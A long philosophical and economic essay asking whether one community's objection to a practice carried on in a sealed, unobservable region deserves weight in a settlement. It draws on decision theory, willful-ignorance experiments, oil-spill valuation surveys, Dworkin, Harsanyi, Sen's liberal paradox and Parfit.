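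When each side objects to what the other makes, even in places it can't see, both can also end up worse off. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a queen who cares only about paperclips and a king who cares only about staples each rule a universe with 100 tons of steel. They have nothing to trade, because each ton that one uses for the other's product is a ton lost to their own. Suppose we add that each gains 1 point per ton of their own product and loses 2 per ton of the other's, wherever it is made. If both use all their steel, each scores 100 − 200 = −100, whereas each would score 0 if both left it alone. Neither can see or punish the other, so each seems to do better by manufacturing, regardless of what the other does. They avoid this outcome only if they think so much alike that each can treat their own restraint as evidence of the other's. Many philosophers would reject that reasoning,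 because neither monarch's restraint causes the other's.

### When a value applies everywhere

A universe-wide value is a state-based preference that applies to every region, wherever the region is and whoever controls it. Such values changed the best plan in the earlier example from Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT*, where the rainbow world and the puppy world are rival hypotheses about what humans value. When each value covered only its own world, the best plan was to give each world its own favourite, which scored 95. Rainbows everywhere became the best plan, with a score of 100, when the values were universe-wide, or "nosy".

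When both worlds count in full under each value, rainbows everywhere are worth 200 if people value rainbows and 0 if they don't, so the 100 is an average. Even a perverse plan that puts puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world is worth 95 instead of 0, because under either value it no longer matters which world the rainbows or puppies are in.

In an intermediate case, each value counts the other world at a fraction *k* of its own. Rainbows everywhere then score 50 + 50*k*, which is more than 95 only if *k* is above 0.9, so a discount of just over 10% makes giving each world its own favourite the best plan again. Such a small discount is enough only because the two payoffs are close. If a world full of puppies were worth 20 instead of 90, rainbows everywhere would be the best plan whenever *k* was above 0.2.

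Demski argues that it can make sense to care about a world that isn't real, because the real world contains facts about it, such as what the AI would have done there, and because someone might simulate it in detail. A person who cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical model of cells on a grid, even when no computer is running it, already has values of this kind. Demski thinks human values may well extend to such worlds, though one could avoid the problem by assuming they don't.

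B's region differs from these hypothetical worlds because it exists alongside A's. If rainbow lovers live in one region and puppy lovers in another, and both have universe-wide values, rainbows everywhere give a total utility of 200 and separate regions give 190. These totals are double the earlier averages, but they now add up different people's utilities. With rainbows everywhere, all 200 points go to the rainbow lovers, so the puppy lovers would be foolish to agree to that.

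A commenter argued that making rainbows everywhere is the right answer. If what people value under either hypothesis doesn't depend on which world we are in, there is no point in finding out, and the AI should make whatever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed, provided that people want the even mixture of rainbows and puppies. If they have one true value and don't yet know which it is, he thought, the plan risks an avoidable catastrophe, because they may turn out to love puppies. But he conceded that the usual case for making an AI learn people's values assumes that those values don't extend to other worlds.

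The commenter's argument is strongest for a single party that is unsure of its values, because that party can treat the plan as a gamble it may win. In a settlement, the puppy lovers already know that they love puppies, so the argument is weaker for them. Even so, as in the example, a value that covers the whole universe gives no weight to borders, and being unable to observe the other side does not change the scores.

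Demski's own remedy is to bargain from the outcome in which the AI learns the true value and acts on it. With universe-wide values, that outcome gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. The bargain therefore rules out rainbows everywhere, which would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing. Demski admits that his method fails when one hypothesis is the exact negative of another. The method maximises the product of everyone's gains, but these two can never both gain, so the product can't rise above zero without making one of them worse off. In a settlement of 100 communities, two with exactly opposed values could stop the formula from favouring a plan that helped the other 98. Most objectors' values are not the exact opposite of anyone else's, because objectors also want things for themselves.

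### The case for indifference

We can never affect galaxies already beyond the horizon, so it is at least practical to treat them as none of our business. Nothing A signs will cause anything to happen there, and grieving over them would spoil lives without helping anybody. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* uses Oesterheld's argument about correlated decisions to argue that even these places may concern us, but this will not persuade people who think that only the effects of a choice matter.

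B's region is different because A can still influence it when the treaty is signed. Suppose someone loads prisoners onto a ship and sends it to a galaxy from which no message can return. She can't excuse herself by saying she will never hear how they are treated, because she, like A, makes her decision before the isolation begins.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* gives a reason why distance shouldn't matter. Suffering is bad for the one who suffers wherever it happens, even in worlds from which we can never receive information. This argument is stronger for practices with victims than for a victimless rite that A considers disgusting. Rules about loyalty or decency may exist mainly so that people can live together, and A could reasonably stop applying them to people it will never live with. This is probably the best case for indifference, and it explains why A can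 care about cruelty in distant places without having to care about table manners there.

Another argument for indifference starts from the size of the universe. Ord notes that the universe may be infinite, with much the same pattern of galaxies everywhere. If so, the practice probably goes on in infinitely many places whatever B does. An objector who only wants it to exist nowhere then cannot get her wish, so she has nothing to gain by bargaining with B. An objector who cares about the number of instances has a different problem, since the total may not be well defined across infinitely many locations. She could still object to B's practice by counting only the instances that her own decision affects, but she would then care about her own responsibility as well as about what exists.

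Caring moderately less about distant galaxies doesn't lead to indifference, because there are so many more of them. Suppose A keeps the 55 galaxies of our own group, and B takes the other 20 billion that we could still affect and carries on a practice A objects to in all of them. A would have to care less than one 360-millionth as much about a distant galaxy as about a nearby one to mind this less than the same practice throughout its own region.

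A may also expect less harm from a distant region because it is so unsure what will happen there. Over billions of years, B's values could drift until nobody remembered the practice, or drift towards something A would find worse. Either possibility should change A's estimate of what B will do, but neither is a reason to care less if B does it.

In ordinary life, distance, ignorance and powerlessness usually go together, so a person who says that remoteness weakens her concern may not know which of the three is responsible. One could ask her to compare two regions that she can influence only by what she signs today. One is just across a wall that no information will ever cross, and the other is a billion light years away but sends back detailed reports. If she cares more about the region behind the wall, her concern weakens with distance rather than isolation, and sealing off a neighbouring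 region would not weaken her objection. If she cares more about the distant one, B would want to know whether she is troubled by the practice or by the reports of it.

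## What people's choices reveal about unseen outcomes

Nobody has had to choose between two sealed regions, so people who answer questions about them are guessing how they would choose. Economists have studied more ordinary choices that separate an outcome from people's knowledge of it. In some experiments, people can take money without finding out whether this costs anyone else anything. People have also said in surveys whether they would pay to protect animals and places they will never see.

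### Money with the consequences hidden

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, adapted the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money an anonymous stranger receives. In the simplest version, the decider could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. The even split cost the decider $1 and gave the stranger $4 more, and 74% of deciders chose it.

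In a second version, a coin toss determined whether the stranger's payoffs stayed the same or switched places:

| Option | Decider | Stranger, if interests conflict | Stranger, if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Deciders knew their own payoffs and could learn the stranger's for free by clicking a button. But Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that 44% didn't click. When interests conflicted, only 37% of all deciders chose B, half the share in the simple version.

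A purely state-based concern for the stranger can't explain this drop. Suppose a decider minds the stranger's $4 loss as much as losing *w* dollars herself, whether or not she knows about it. In the simple version, she chooses B if *w* is above 1. In the hidden version, choosing A without looking is worth 6 − *w*/2 to her, since it has a 50% chance of hurting the stranger. If she looks and then chooses generously, she gets $6 half the time and $5 the other half, which averages $5.50. Looking is better whenever *w* is above 1, so everyone who is generous in the simple version should click.

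A belief-based concern can explain the drop if suspecting that she is hurting the stranger bothers the decider much less than being certain of it. Suppose she loses *wp*² dollars, where *p* is her credence that she is hurting the stranger. She now loses only *w*/4 dollars by choosing A blindly, so she looks only if *w* is above 2. A decider with a *w* of 1.5 would be generous when she knew the consequences and would avoid learning them when she could. In the earlier worked example, an objector whose distress grew with credence in this way was better off behind a seal, even if the seal didn't change what B did.

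*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment on the original study, tested whether people in that study had just been too lazy to click. Each decider had to open one of two folders, so looking took no more effort than not looking, and even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Generous choices fell from 78% to 22% when interests conflicted. But the experiment had only 54 students, half of them deciders, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

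*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) provides the best overall estimate, based on 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty percent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and the chance to avoid it reduced the share of altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by members of the team, gives the fall as 55% to 39%. The typical effect is therefore much smaller than in the original experiment, and many people are generous even when they can easily avoid knowing.

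People also care about what others know. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let deciders leave a $10 dictator game with $9, in which case the stranger got nothing and never learned of the game. About a third left, although they could have stayed and kept all $10. Almost nobody left when the stranger would never learn of the game anyway. B might want a seal for a similar reason, to avoid A's disapproval.

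### Reasons for not looking

People may avoid learning how their choices affect others so they can be selfish without feeling selfish, but they may also have other reasons. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) gave the decider's payoff to a third person, so neither option benefited the decider. Many people still didn't check how their choice would affect the other person. From experiments with 4,626 participants, Exley and Kessler concluded that concern for one's image explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the standard game. The rest might come from inattention, confusion, fear of bad news, or reluctance to trade one person's interests against another's.

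tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, had 878 people make decisions of several kinds over ten days. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% didn't look at the charity's payoff. When they divided it between two charities, and had to weigh fairness against the total amount given, 20.4% didn't look. Even when one option was plainly better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13.5% chose without finding out which it was.

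The same people made all these decisions, so the researchers could look for those who seemed to want an excuse. Such people would avoid information only when their own money was at stake, and would be generous when they knew the consequences but selfish when they could avoid knowing them. Only about 21% of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake fit this pattern.

A usually gains nothing from B's practice, so A is more like someone choosing between two charities than someone tempted by an extra dollar. That changes if B offers A a larger share of the galaxies in return for a seal. A would then gain from not knowing, and the experiments suggest that some communities would accept and ask few questions. Accepting wouldn't show that a community has no state-based objection, because it may be avoiding details that would make it feel bound to refuse.

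We can't infer from the experiments what proportion of objectors would behave this way. Grossman and Hua obtained rates of ignorance from 14 published studies, ranging from 16% to 73%. In one experiment the rate fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and fell again when they saw the information unless they declined it. Grossman and Hua also report that studies in Norway found no effect, and that a 2025 study of whether eating meat leads people to avoid information about its harms had mixed results.

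### Valuing what one will never use

Economists once gave little weight to people's wish that a wild place continue to exist. John Krutilla, an economist at Resources for the Future, helped change this. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf, 2016) explains that Krutilla co-wrote a 1958 book on river development that treated the appeal of wilderness as separate from economic efficiency. By 1967, in "Conservation Reconsidered", he argued that the loss of a wild canyon was as real a cost of a dam as any other. He wrote that preserving a scenic wonder or a fragile ecosystem was part of many people's "real income", and that some valued the "mere existence" of biological and geological variety. Economists came to call this existence value.

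Existence value sounds like a state-based preference, but descriptions of it often mix up the existence of a thing with the knowledge that it exists. Krutilla wrote of people to whom the loss of a species causes "acute distress", which they could feel only if they heard about the loss. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *How Much Is God Worth?* describes his proposal as putting a value on the knowledge that a wilderness or an endangered species exists. Bartuska, introducing another of Krutilla's 1967 articles, mentions someone 2,000 miles away who values "just the knowledge" that public lands remain in their natural state. If she values only that knowledge, she would lose nothing if someone secretly paved over the lands.

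### Pricing two oil spills

Economists estimate such values with contingent valuation surveys, which ask people what they would pay for something they can't buy in a shop. The method became controversial after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Richard Carson and colleagues, working for the state government, interviewed 1,043 people across the United States, few of whom were likely ever to visit the polluted coast. They described a plan for ships to escort tankers and prevent another such spill, and asked whether people would vote for it if it cost their household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120. The median household was willing to pay about $31, which came to about $2.8 billion nationally.

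In 1993 a panel of leading economists convened by the US government's ocean agency accepted that existence value could be included in such assessments, but only with great care. Carson later worked with Richard Bishop and 18 others on a survey about the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which a BP well released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) introduces the survey by asking whether people can put a value on protecting a place they have never visited and probably never will.

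Interviewers spoke to 3,656 adults in their homes in 2013 and 2014. They said another spill would happen within 15 years, described a programme that would prevent the damage from it, and asked each person to vote on the programme at one of five one-time tax amounts. Some respondents heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about injuries to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

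| Tax per household | Voted for, short list | Voted for, long list |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

The researchers wanted a cautious estimate of the average household's willingness to pay, so they counted a household that would pay somewhere between $65 and $135 as willing to pay only $65. With the long list, 57.7% would pay the first $15, 48.8% would pay the next $50, and so on. These steps add up as follows:

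0.577 × 15 + 0.488 × 50 + 0.380 × 70 + 0.346 × 130 + 0.281 × 170 ≈ $152

UC San Diego's *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (2017) reports a total of $17.2 billion, which is the published figure of $153 per household multiplied by about 112.6 million households.

Nobody paid the tax, but the researchers tried to make the vote feel real. Each household received a letter from the US Department of Commerce explaining that the study mattered for policy. If a respondent thinks her vote might influence the decision, and that she would have to pay the tax, she does best to vote for the outcome she prefers.

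The $153 includes more than existence value, since some respondents fish in the Gulf or go to its beaches. People would pay $136 to prevent the short list of injuries, so preventing the longer list was worth an extra $17 to them. That $17 is better evidence about unseen things because hardly anyone will ever see a deep-water coral, although some people may have been thinking about fishing or watching dolphins.

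### Moral satisfaction and the number of birds

Critics doubted that surveys like these measured the value of the animals. In 1992 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch reported a telephone survey of people around Vancouver. They asked one group about a broad package of environmental services, another only about preparing for disasters, and a third only about rescue equipment and trained staff. Each item was a small part of the one before, but people offered about the same amount for all three. They also found that people would pay most for the causes that other people expected to find most morally satisfying to support. They concluded that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause, which a small programme can provide about as well as a large one.

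In 1994 the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman made the point about scale by citing a survey that asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil-covered ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people were paying for birds, one would expect them to offer much more than an extra 10% to save a hundred times as many.

The economist Michael Hanemann replied that the survey had also given the deaths as percentages of the bird population. These were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%", so respondents may reasonably have thought that all three losses were small. The researchers had also recruited people in shopping malls instead of interviewing a proper sample at home. Defenders pointed to other surveys in which people did offer more for larger benefits, and noted that economic theory doesn't require value to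 rise in proportion to quantity. Someone who would pay $80 to save a few thousand birds might have little left to spend on the rest. (Both sides had backers with money at stake. Exxon funded much of the critics' research, and Alaska had commissioned Carson's survey for its case against Exxon.)

According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Putting a value on natural assets*, the Deepwater Horizon survey answered criticisms of the earlier assessments. Support was higher with the longer list of injuries at every tax amount, and the researchers' statistical tests confirmed that people responded to scale. But the difference in value was a modest $17, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published standard errors runs from about −$1 to $35. A critic could also ask why so much additional wildlife was worth only 12.5% more. This is hard to resolve because nobody has an independent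 measure of what it should have been worth.

### Whether a comforting belief would be enough

If A mainly wants moral satisfaction, B could provide it without giving up anything. The treaty could include a condemnation of the practice, or B could send A a false report that the practice had ended. Neither would give A what it wants if A wants the practice not to exist.

Sensitivity to scale doesn't show whether an objector cares about the state of the world or only about her beliefs. An objector who wants there to be no instance of the practice anywhere may mind one instance as much as a million, so her objection is state-based but insensitive to scale. Someone who cares only about her beliefs may be very sensitive to scale, because hearing about 200,000 dead birds upsets her more than hearing about 2,000. Survey respondents know only what the interviewer tells them, so the two kinds of people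 could give identical answers.

Moral satisfaction also depends on the facts more than the term suggests. Like the deceived child in Nozick's example, people who pay to save birds presumably feel good because of what they believe, which is that the birds will live. They can enjoy giving and still want the gift to work.

The surveys can't separate these motives because a successful programme would both protect the animals and let people believe that they were safe. A survey could offer respondents a choice between two programmes with the same tax, one that prevents the spill but that everyone later hears has failed, and one that fails but that everyone hears has succeeded. This repeats the false-belief test with taxpayers in place of A, so it would also need Sen's check on whether respondents were choosing for the good feeling.

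The experiment on Alex's annotated books comes closer to this test than either oil-spill survey, though its stakes were small. The surveys have higher stakes and concern distant places, but an oil spill is an accident nobody wants, whereas B wants to continue its practice. A taxpayer who would pay $153 to protect the Gulf's wildlife might pay nothing to stop strangers from performing a rite she dislikes, or might think she had no right to stop them.

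### What people would want on reflection

People may reject any of these choices after thinking about them. In tho Pesch and colleagues' study, 17% of participants gave to the charity when they could see the consequences, but made the selfish choice when they had the option not to look. If one of them noticed this, she might decide that she should have looked, or that she had given only because she felt she had to and would rather keep the money. The first response would strengthen the case for treating her concern as state-based, and the second would weaken it. The published results don't show which is more common.

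Someone who offers $80 to save 2,000 birds and $80 to save 200,000 can similarly raise the larger offer, lower the smaller one, or say that she was never paying for a number of birds, once she sees both questions together. When ignorance is no longer the default and people have to choose whether to look, many do, which suggests that some ignorance would disappear after very little thought. But about half of the deciders in Larson and Capra's study opened the folder that kept them ignorant, even though opening the other one was just as easy.

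Reflection also requires information, which a seal would cut off. A community that is unsure what kind of objection it has should therefore learn as much as it can about B's practice before agreeing to a seal, even if it would rather not know.

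## Whether preferences about other people's unseen affairs should count

Suppose A has learned all it can about B's practice and still wants it not to happen, whether or not anyone in A ever hears of it again. A seal can't satisfy that preference, but a settlement doesn't have to satisfy every preference. Some philosophers and economists think that preferences about how other people live should carry no weight in deciding what those people may do. If they are right, B can say that A's objection shouldn't count, and needn't claim that hiding the practice meets it.

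### Dworkin's case for ignoring them

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get myself, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that he thought the right to equal consideration and respect protects people's personal preferences but not their external ones. He did not think equal respect meant equal shares. In a 1976 article in The New York Review of Books, he imagined a parent with one dose of a drug and two children, one dying of a disease and the other merely uncomfortable because of it. He argued that tossing a coin for the dose would not show the children equal concern.

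Dworkin criticized the kind of utilitarianism under which governments should satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, weighting them only by their strength. He thought it was appealing because it seems to treat everyone's preferences equally. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), he described a community in which many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If the government counts this wish too, Sarah gets more than other people because she is popular.

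Suppose Sarah and Tom want the same plot of land, which is worth 5 points to her and 8 to him. Tom should get it. But if four of Sarah's admirers would each gain a point from her getting it, her side has 9 points and she gets the land. Hostile preferences add up in the same way. If a practice is worth 8 points to community B, and each of 99 other communities dislikes it by 0.1, their dislike totals 9.9 points and outweighs B's interest.

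Dworkin originally called this a form of double counting, because Sarah's preferences count once as her own and again through her admirers. Hart objected that nobody's preferences count twice, because the admirers have preferences of their own, and that discarding these would fail to treat the admirers as equals. Dworkin replied that this might be true of votes, since a man who votes for Sarah's success has no vote left for his own. But he argued that someone who reports an extra preference to a utilitarian government keeps the full weight of all his others.

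This answers the complaint that the admirers lose out, but it doesn't show that anyone counts twice. In the land example, the extra 4 points belong to four real people. Dworkin decided not to insist on the phrase and relied on a different argument, about a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. A utilitarian could offer to count the Nazi's disappointment without endorsing his theory. Dworkin thought this offer contradictory, because utilitarianism holds that nobody is more entitled to satisfaction than anyone else. A government can't have a duty both to defeat the Nazi's theory and to satisfy his preference as energetically as any other.

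Dworkin made the same argument about laws against homosexuality. Hart thought that a ban based on a utilitarian calculation implied only that the minority was too small to outweigh the majority. Dworkin agreed that this would be true if the ban really protected the majority from violent crime. But if the calculation favored the ban only because it counted the majority's disgust, he argued, the minority would be suffering because other people despised how it lived.

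Dworkin's argument is less effective against A than against a utilitarian government. He conceded that a "thin theory" of how to choose a constitution for people who hold different political theories could, without contradiction, give the Nazi's preference and the utilitarian's equal weight, because it would still be neutral between them. Communities negotiating a settlement are in roughly this position. If A has never accepted that everyone's preferences about their own lives deserve equal weight, it can ask B to take its objection into account without contradicting itself.

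Dworkin's view might still allow A to have a seal. He doubted that anyone could separate the moral disapproval in people's dislike of public pornography from their other motives. Some people, for example, dislike being reminded of what their neighbours are "getting away with". He therefore allowed restrictions on display if even the people restricted would not consider the damage serious. The law could confine pornography shops to certain districts if customers had to travel no further than people shopping for diamonds or second-hand books. By the same test, A could ask for a seal if B's members had little wish to visit A or publish there, but it couldn't ask B to stop.

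### Kind wishes

Filtering out external preferences removes kind wishes as well as hostile ones. It would discard much existence value, for instance, since people who value a distant wilderness usually want others to leave it alone. A reader of The New York Review of Books raised this problem in 1976, arguing that the case for a welfare programme or any form of charity must depend on external preferences.

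Dworkin replied that there was nothing wrong with holding external preferences, and that nobody could be a liberal without some. He objected only to treating their popularity as a justification for a policy. A welfare programme could be justified by the personal preferences it satisfied, or by a direct argument that it was fair. Either justification would be just as good if most people opposed the programme.

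This reply works well when the calculation already includes the people who need help. The sick want treatment, and their wish counts whether or not anyone sympathises with them. If sympathy counted too, a sick person with many friends would have a stronger claim than an equally sick person with none.

Ignoring preferences about other people's unseen affairs works badly if the calculation also leaves out the people harmed. Suppose B practises its custom on captives who belong to neither community. The captives lose 12 points, B's members gain 8, and A's members, who object, lose 6. If the settlement counts everyone, the practice scores −4 even without A's objection. If it counts only the communities that sign, A's objection is the only part of the calculation that reflects the captives' suffering. The practice then scores 2 with the objection included and 8 without it.

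The practice survives in both cases, so A's sympathy is a poor substitute for counting the captives. It reflects how much outsiders care, which may be much less than the captives suffer. But if nobody counts the captives, discarding A's objection weakens their position further. Anyone who wants the filter should first make sure that the settlement counts everyone who will live under it.

### Harsanyi's exclusions

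The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who wanted to exclude less, at least to begin with. His *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* starts from a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that only a person's own wants and preferences can ultimately decide what is good or bad for him. Harsanyi corrected these preferences for mistakes by asking what the person would want if he had all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. He then excluded some preferences that might survive this correction, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

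Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences because he thought our moral obligations to others rest on goodwill and sympathy. However much goodwill I feel towards X, it can't oblige me to help X hurt Y out of spite. A malicious person remains a member of the moral community, he wrote, but "not with his whole personality".

This exclusion keeps most kind wishes in the calculation. A's objection still counts if A wants to protect B's captives out of sympathy for them, but an envious neighbour's wish for B to have less does not count.

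The main difficulty is deciding which preferences are antisocial. Harsanyi admitted that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had proposed ignoring all illegitimate interests, gave no clear criterion for identifying them. He also acknowledged that J.J.C. Smart, a fellow utilitarian, took the contrary view. A might abhor a rite in B's region because it hates B's people, believes that God forbids the rite, or fears for the souls of those who take part. A's demand would be the same in each case, and B would have a strong incentive to accuse A of hatred.

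The exclusion also fits awkwardly with one of Harsanyi's axioms, under which X is morally better than Y if at least one person prefers X and nobody prefers Y. Suppose a spiteful man wants a pond in a sealed valley to dry up, and nobody else cares about the pond. The axiom implies that it would be better if the pond dried up, even though the exclusion gives the man's wish no weight. Harsanyi could apply the axiom only to preferences that survive the exclusion, but he would then need the criterion that he admitted was missing.

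Harsanyi later went further in a note to *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), where he considered preferences about the distant future and "remote parts of the universe". He expected sensible people to give these preferences so little priority that they would hardly affect anyone's utility, but he still wanted to exclude them from the social calculation, along with all other external preferences.

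He didn't think external preferences were selfish, and the same paper argues that parents make sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness. But his prediction about priorities may be wrong for a settlement on a cosmic scale. A sensible person can ignore remote places she can't influence, but A does have influence, because A is deciding whether to give B 20 billion galaxies.

### Prude, Lewd and the book

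External preferences can cause problems even if nobody adds up points. For example, Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, thought society should leave it entirely to you whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if most people are "nosey enough" to have a view. He then showed that even very weak protection for such choices can conflict with what everyone wants.

His best-known illustration involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men called Prude and Lewd. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G.A. Cohen's explanation of their preferences. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it, because he thinks Lewd's reading it would be more dangerous.

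| Rank | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | *c*: nobody reads | *a*: Prude reads |
| Middle | *a*: Prude reads | *b*: Lewd reads |
| Worst | *b*: Lewd reads | *c*: nobody reads |

Sen wanted a rule that ranks the outcomes for society whatever preferences people have. It must respect a minimal liberty, so that each man's preference decides between two outcomes that differ only in whether he himself reads. It must also respect the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society does too. These requirements give the following results:

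1. Outcomes *a* and *c* differ only in whether Prude reads. He prefers not to, so society ranks *c* above *a*.
2. Outcomes *b* and *c* differ only in whether Lewd reads. He prefers to, so society ranks *b* above *c*.
3. Both men prefer *a* to *b*, so society ranks *a* above *b*.

Society therefore prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. Econlib describes this cycle as tying the liberal society in knots, because whichever outcome society chooses, it ranks another higher.

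Sen's example does not separate the two men, but his framework can be applied to a version in which each sits in a sealed room and can never learn what the other reads. Prude still prefers *c* to *a*, Lewd prefers *b* to *c*, and both prefer *a* to *b*. The same three steps follow, because the men rank the outcomes by who reads the book, regardless of who sees it being read.

The walls would help if each man cared only about his own reading and what he witnessed. Prude would then rank *b* and *c* equally, with *a* last. Lewd, who could no longer enjoy Prude's embarrassment, would rank *b* first and be indifferent between *a* and *c*. Both men would prefer *b* to *a*, which would reverse step 3 and give society a consistent ranking of *b*, then *c*, then *a*.

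Dworkin's filter, which counts only personal preferences, produces the same ranking without any walls. Prude wants not to read the book and Lewd wants to read it, so Lewd reads it, even though both men would rather Prude did when they take everything they care about into account.

One could reply that liberty doesn't prevent Prude and Lewd from getting what they want. A right to decide what you read includes a right to make a deal about it, and nobody has coerced Prude if he agrees to read the book to keep it from Lewd. But sealed rooms make this deal hard to trust. Once Prude had the book behind a closed door, he would prefer to leave it unread. Lewd likes that outcome least, so he would have good reason not to hand the book over.

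Defining liberty differently may not avoid the paradox either. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, List (2004) argues that a version of the paradox also affects Philip Pettit's republican account, which holds that people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over their choices.

A settlement with only one objector need not produce a cycle. If A wants B's practice to stop, and B wants to continue and has no interest in A's affairs, B will use its liberty to continue, and there is no other outcome that both would prefer. A cycle arises only when communities care more about each other's conduct than about their own, and many probably don't. Those that do will still have the problem after sealing their borders.

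### Whether an unseen practice is bad for A

B might accept that A's objection is sincere but deny that A is any worse off. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger on a train who describes her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again and his desire won't last. He wants her to succeed even if he has stopped caring by the time it happens.

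Parfit contrasts this with desires we have because we expect to feel pleased if they come true or distressed if they don't. Many of these apply only while we have them. A's wish not to be troubled by the thought of B's practice is one of these, so it lapses if A forgets about the practice. Like Parfit's hope for the woman on the train, A's wish that the practice not happen need not lapse when A forgets.

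Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to the same book, describes a different stranger, whose disease people believe is fatal. Parfit strongly wants him to recover but never sees him again. The stranger is cured, and Parfit never learns of it. The unrestricted desire-fulfilment theory holds that whatever best fulfils all of a person's desires is best for that person, so it implies that the cure makes Parfit's own life go better. He found this implausible and rejected the theory.

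The Success Theory, as Parfit called it, counts only desires about one's own life. It differs from hedonism because these desires, such as the wish not to be deceived, can go unfulfilled without one's knowledge. Parfit gave the example of an exile who can never hear from his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, the Success Theory does not count this as bad for the exile, however much he wanted the child to live. But if the children's lives go wrong because he brought them up badly, that is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't.

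A might try to recast its objection as a desire about itself, the desire to be a people who share the universe with no such practice. Parfit anticipated this move. When he cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Similarly, on the Success Theory, wanting to live the life of someone whose children flourish isn't really a desire about one's own life.

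Some objectors, however, do have a claim about their own lives. Parfit strongly wanted Venice to survive, but said that a flood there after his death would not make his life worse. If he had worked for fifty years to save the city, the flood would make his life's work a failure, and on the Success Theory, that would make his life worse. A community could make the same claim if it had spent generations trying to end B's practice, but not if it had merely disapproved of it.

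Even if A has no such history and the unseen practice does A's members no harm, the settlement may still have to take account of what happens in B's region. The avalanche was very bad for the exile's child, though not for the exile. He wanted the child to live for the child's sake, and it would be strange to tell him that his wish was misguided because the death wouldn't affect him.

B's argument about well-being therefore answers only some objections. It is a good answer if A asks for compensation because the practice makes A's own life worse, but it doesn't address the objection that the practice hurts the captives. Even someone who thinks that a settlement should consider only how well people's lives go would have to consider the captives' lives.

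### Why B might have to listen anyway

An objection can matter because it deserves moral weight or because the objector can refuse to sign. Suppose A can expect 50 points without a settlement. The proposed treaty would be worth 60 to A if A ignored B's practice, but A's objection to the practice lowers that to 45. An arbitrator who ignored external preferences such as this objection would tell A that it gains 10 points by signing. By its own ranking, A loses 5, so it has no reason to sign.

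B could then offer A something worth more than 5 points, or cut back the practice, even while thinking A's objection absurd. Dworkin recognised this difference when he wrote that the popularity of a social programme affects its chance of acceptance but not its merits. He said that England's 1967 reform of its laws against homosexual acts would have been just as right if hardly any heterosexuals had wanted it, but that it couldn't have happened without their support.

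Bargaining power is a poor guide to what a settlement should contain. A powerful community that objects to mixed marriages in B's region could extract more concessions than a weak one that objects to torture.

The communities might still agree to stop raising external objections out of self-interest, for reasons unrelated to Dworkin's. Suppose 100 communities each have a practice worth 8 points to themselves, and each loses 0.05 points for every other community's practice because it dislikes that practice. Each community scores 8 − 99 × 0.05, or about 3, if all the practices continue, and 0 if all are banned, so they would all gain by promising to leave one another alone.

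The promise is less attractive if the communities dislike one another's practices more. At 0.1 points per practice, each community scores 8 − 9.9 = −1.9 if they all carry on, so they would all prefer to ban everything. They break even at about 0.08 points per practice. A community that felt much more strongly than the others might also refuse to join, and a principle it had never accepted couldn't oblige it to.

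### A rite and a prison

Suppose B has two customs. Its adults burn portraits of their own ancestors in a ceremony that A considers a desecration, and everyone who takes part does so gladly. B also holds captives, who suffer and want to leave. A loses 6 points from each custom, will never see either, and wants both to stop. Both objections are state-based and external.

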